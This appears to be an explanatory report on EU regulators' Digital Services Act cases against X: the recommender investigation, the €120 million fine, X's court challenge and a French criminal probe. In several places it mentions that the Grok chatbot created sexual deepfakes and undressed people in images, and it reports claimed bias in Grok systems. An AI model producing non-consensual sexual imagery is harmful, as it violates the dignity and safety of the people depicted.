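The Commission's investigation of ranking is older, dating from December 2023. It concerns whether X has assessed and reduced the systemic risks of its recommender systems. In January 2026 the Commission extended it to include "the impact of [X's] recently announced switch to a Grok-based recommender system" (reprinted in Mann, 2026, *EC probes Grok, X*).

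This wording does not support the claim that Grok replaced engagement metrics. The Commission published it six days after X released the code for Phoenix and two months before the March headlines, so it cannot refer to the update that Bier announced. It also repeats X's own description of the switch and includes no finding about what the new ranker does.

Stopping the chatbot from undressing people in images would not change how Phoenix orders posts. The two investigations could still overlap, because an image that gets many reactions can reach more people through the feed. So the Commission may need to examine how the feed ranks posts to find out how far the images spread.

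The Decoder also connected the extended investigation to "strong bias" in newer Grok systems. That kind of bias would more likely reach users' feeds through Grok's labels than through Phoenix, which shares only an architecture with Grok. The Commission did not mention the labels, but the phrase "Grok-based recommender system" seems broad enough to include them.

X's own risk reports may be of limited help. Vergnolle found that none of its three annual reports mentioned or assessed Grok as a potential risk, and she argues that they should have, because Grok is either part of X's service or a related system. She is discussing the chatbot, and the reports may have been too early to cover the new ranker. But the reports show how much a company can leave out when it assesses itself. One of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item".

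On January 8, 2026, the Commission also ordered X to keep all internal documents and data relating to Grok until the end of the year. This extended a 2025 order about X's algorithms and the spread of illegal content. The earlier order may be more useful for examining ranking, because documents from late 2025 could show when X switched to Phoenix and which risks it considered.

### How far the ranking case has come

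A DSA case normally has three stages. The Commission first opens formal proceedings to investigate a suspected breach. If it finds enough evidence, it issues preliminary findings, and the company can read the file and reply. Only after that can the Commission decide that the company broke the law and fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The company can also offer binding commitments to settle the case.

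The European Commission does not appear to have issued preliminary findings on X's ranking, three years after opening the case. Writing on December 3, 2026, Vergnolle treated the outcome of the chatbot investigation as undecided too. The same day, the Commission issued preliminary findings in a case against Meta that it had opened four months after X's. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), it accuses Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements.

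A case against TikTok is a closer comparison. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the European Commission objects to the "rabbit hole effect" of TikTok's recommender system. The Commission is therefore willing to challenge a ranking system's effects as well as missing paperwork. But the finding is preliminary, and X's feed could have different effects.

The Commission can request information from X, conduct interviews and carry out inspections. It could use these powers to check whether X runs the ranking system it publishes, which outsiders cannot determine by reading the code. The Commission has not said that it has done so.

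### The €120 million fine

The one decision against X under the DSA came on December 5, 2025, when the Commission fined it €120 million. According to Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, it was the first such decision under the law. The European Commission's *Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025) gives three grounds:

- X's blue checkmark deceived users, because anyone could pay for a "verified" account.
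- X's public archive of advertisements was not transparent enough.
- X failed to give researchers access to public data.

The decision came out of the same proceedings as the ranking investigation, but none of its three grounds was about ranking. In the first, the Commission objected that the checkmark misled people about accounts, which could expose them to scams. This objection was separate from the boost that Twitter's 2023 code gave to paying subscribers' posts, and it would apply equally to a chronological feed.

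The ground about research data matters more for the feed, though only indirectly. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), published on July 16, reports that X agreed to give eligible researchers free access to public data, process their applications faster, and stop using its terms to forbid them from collecting public data automatically (scraping). Free access would help researchers compare what people post with what the feed promotes, but they would still need participants or internal records to see what X showed each person.

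In June, the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, judged the plan insufficient. It called the proposed changes partly adequate and objected mainly to weaknesses in how X would audit them. The Commission still accepted the plan, after clarifying several points for X to consider. X has six months, until mid-January 2027, to carry out the plan and must then submit an independent audit.

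### X's court challenge and the US objections

Two of X's companies and Musk have also brought separate cases before the EU's General Court in Luxembourg to overturn the decision. On September 24, 2026, the US government applied to intervene on their side. The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) states that this is the first challenge to a DSA enforcement action to reach the court.

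The department's main objections are that the Commission tried to extend its authority to American companies that neither operate nor have a presence in the EU, and that it looked past X's corporate structure to Musk and his other, unrelated businesses. The decision made the companies and Musk jointly liable and based the fine on the turnover of "the single economic unit ultimately controlled by Elon Musk" or of X Holdings.

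Any future fine over ranking could depend on which companies' turnover counts. The maximum fine is 6% of turnover, so each additional billion euros counted raises it by €60 million. SpaceX acquired X's parent company two months after the decision, so X would find it harder to argue in a new case that SpaceX is unrelated to the social network.

*EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026), an Associated Press article, reports that US officials have also called the DSA a form of online censorship. That criticism fits the December fine poorly, since none of the fine's grounds limited what people could post. It would be stronger if the Commission ordered X to show people less of some kind of legal content. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier replied that the EU had a "sovereign right" to make such laws and "a lot of evidence", and that the court would decide.

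### The French criminal investigation

*Justicia francesa cita a declarar a Musk y allana sede de X* (Morales, 2026) reports that French prosecutors began investigating alleged bias in X's algorithm in early 2025, after complaints from members of parliament. Prosecutors later added suspected complicity in distributing child sexual abuse images and the sexual deepfakes that the Grok chatbot created. French police and Europol searched X's Paris office on February 3, 2026.

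Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026), which relies on the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, lists boosting engagement with far-right extremist content among the allegations. Studies have found that the feed amplified right-leaning posts in 2023 and 2024, but that alone would not prove a crime, since users' reactions could have caused it. Internal messages or records of changed settings would be much stronger evidence that someone at X intended the amplification.

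The original complaints also came before Phoenix, the Grok-based ranker, apparently took over the feed. Even if judges found that X had manipulated its algorithm in 2024, for example, that would not show that Phoenix was biased.

Musk did not appear when prosecutors summoned him for questioning on April 20. On May 7 the Paris prosecutor handed the case to investigating judges, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). The prosecutor asked them to place Musk, former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies, including X Corp and xAI, under formal investigation. Under French law, this step requires serious or consistent evidence that a suspect took part in an offense. It is not a conviction, and the judges can still drop the case. Musk had denied the initial accusations in July 2025 and called the investigation "politically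 motivated".

In late August 2026, Johanna Brousse, head of the Paris prosecutor's cybercrime section, was still pressing for Musk to face formal investigation. According to Noude's *Elon Musk* (2026), she argued for this in her book *Cybercombattante*, due out on September 2. This suggests that the judges had not yet granted the request when she wrote the book.
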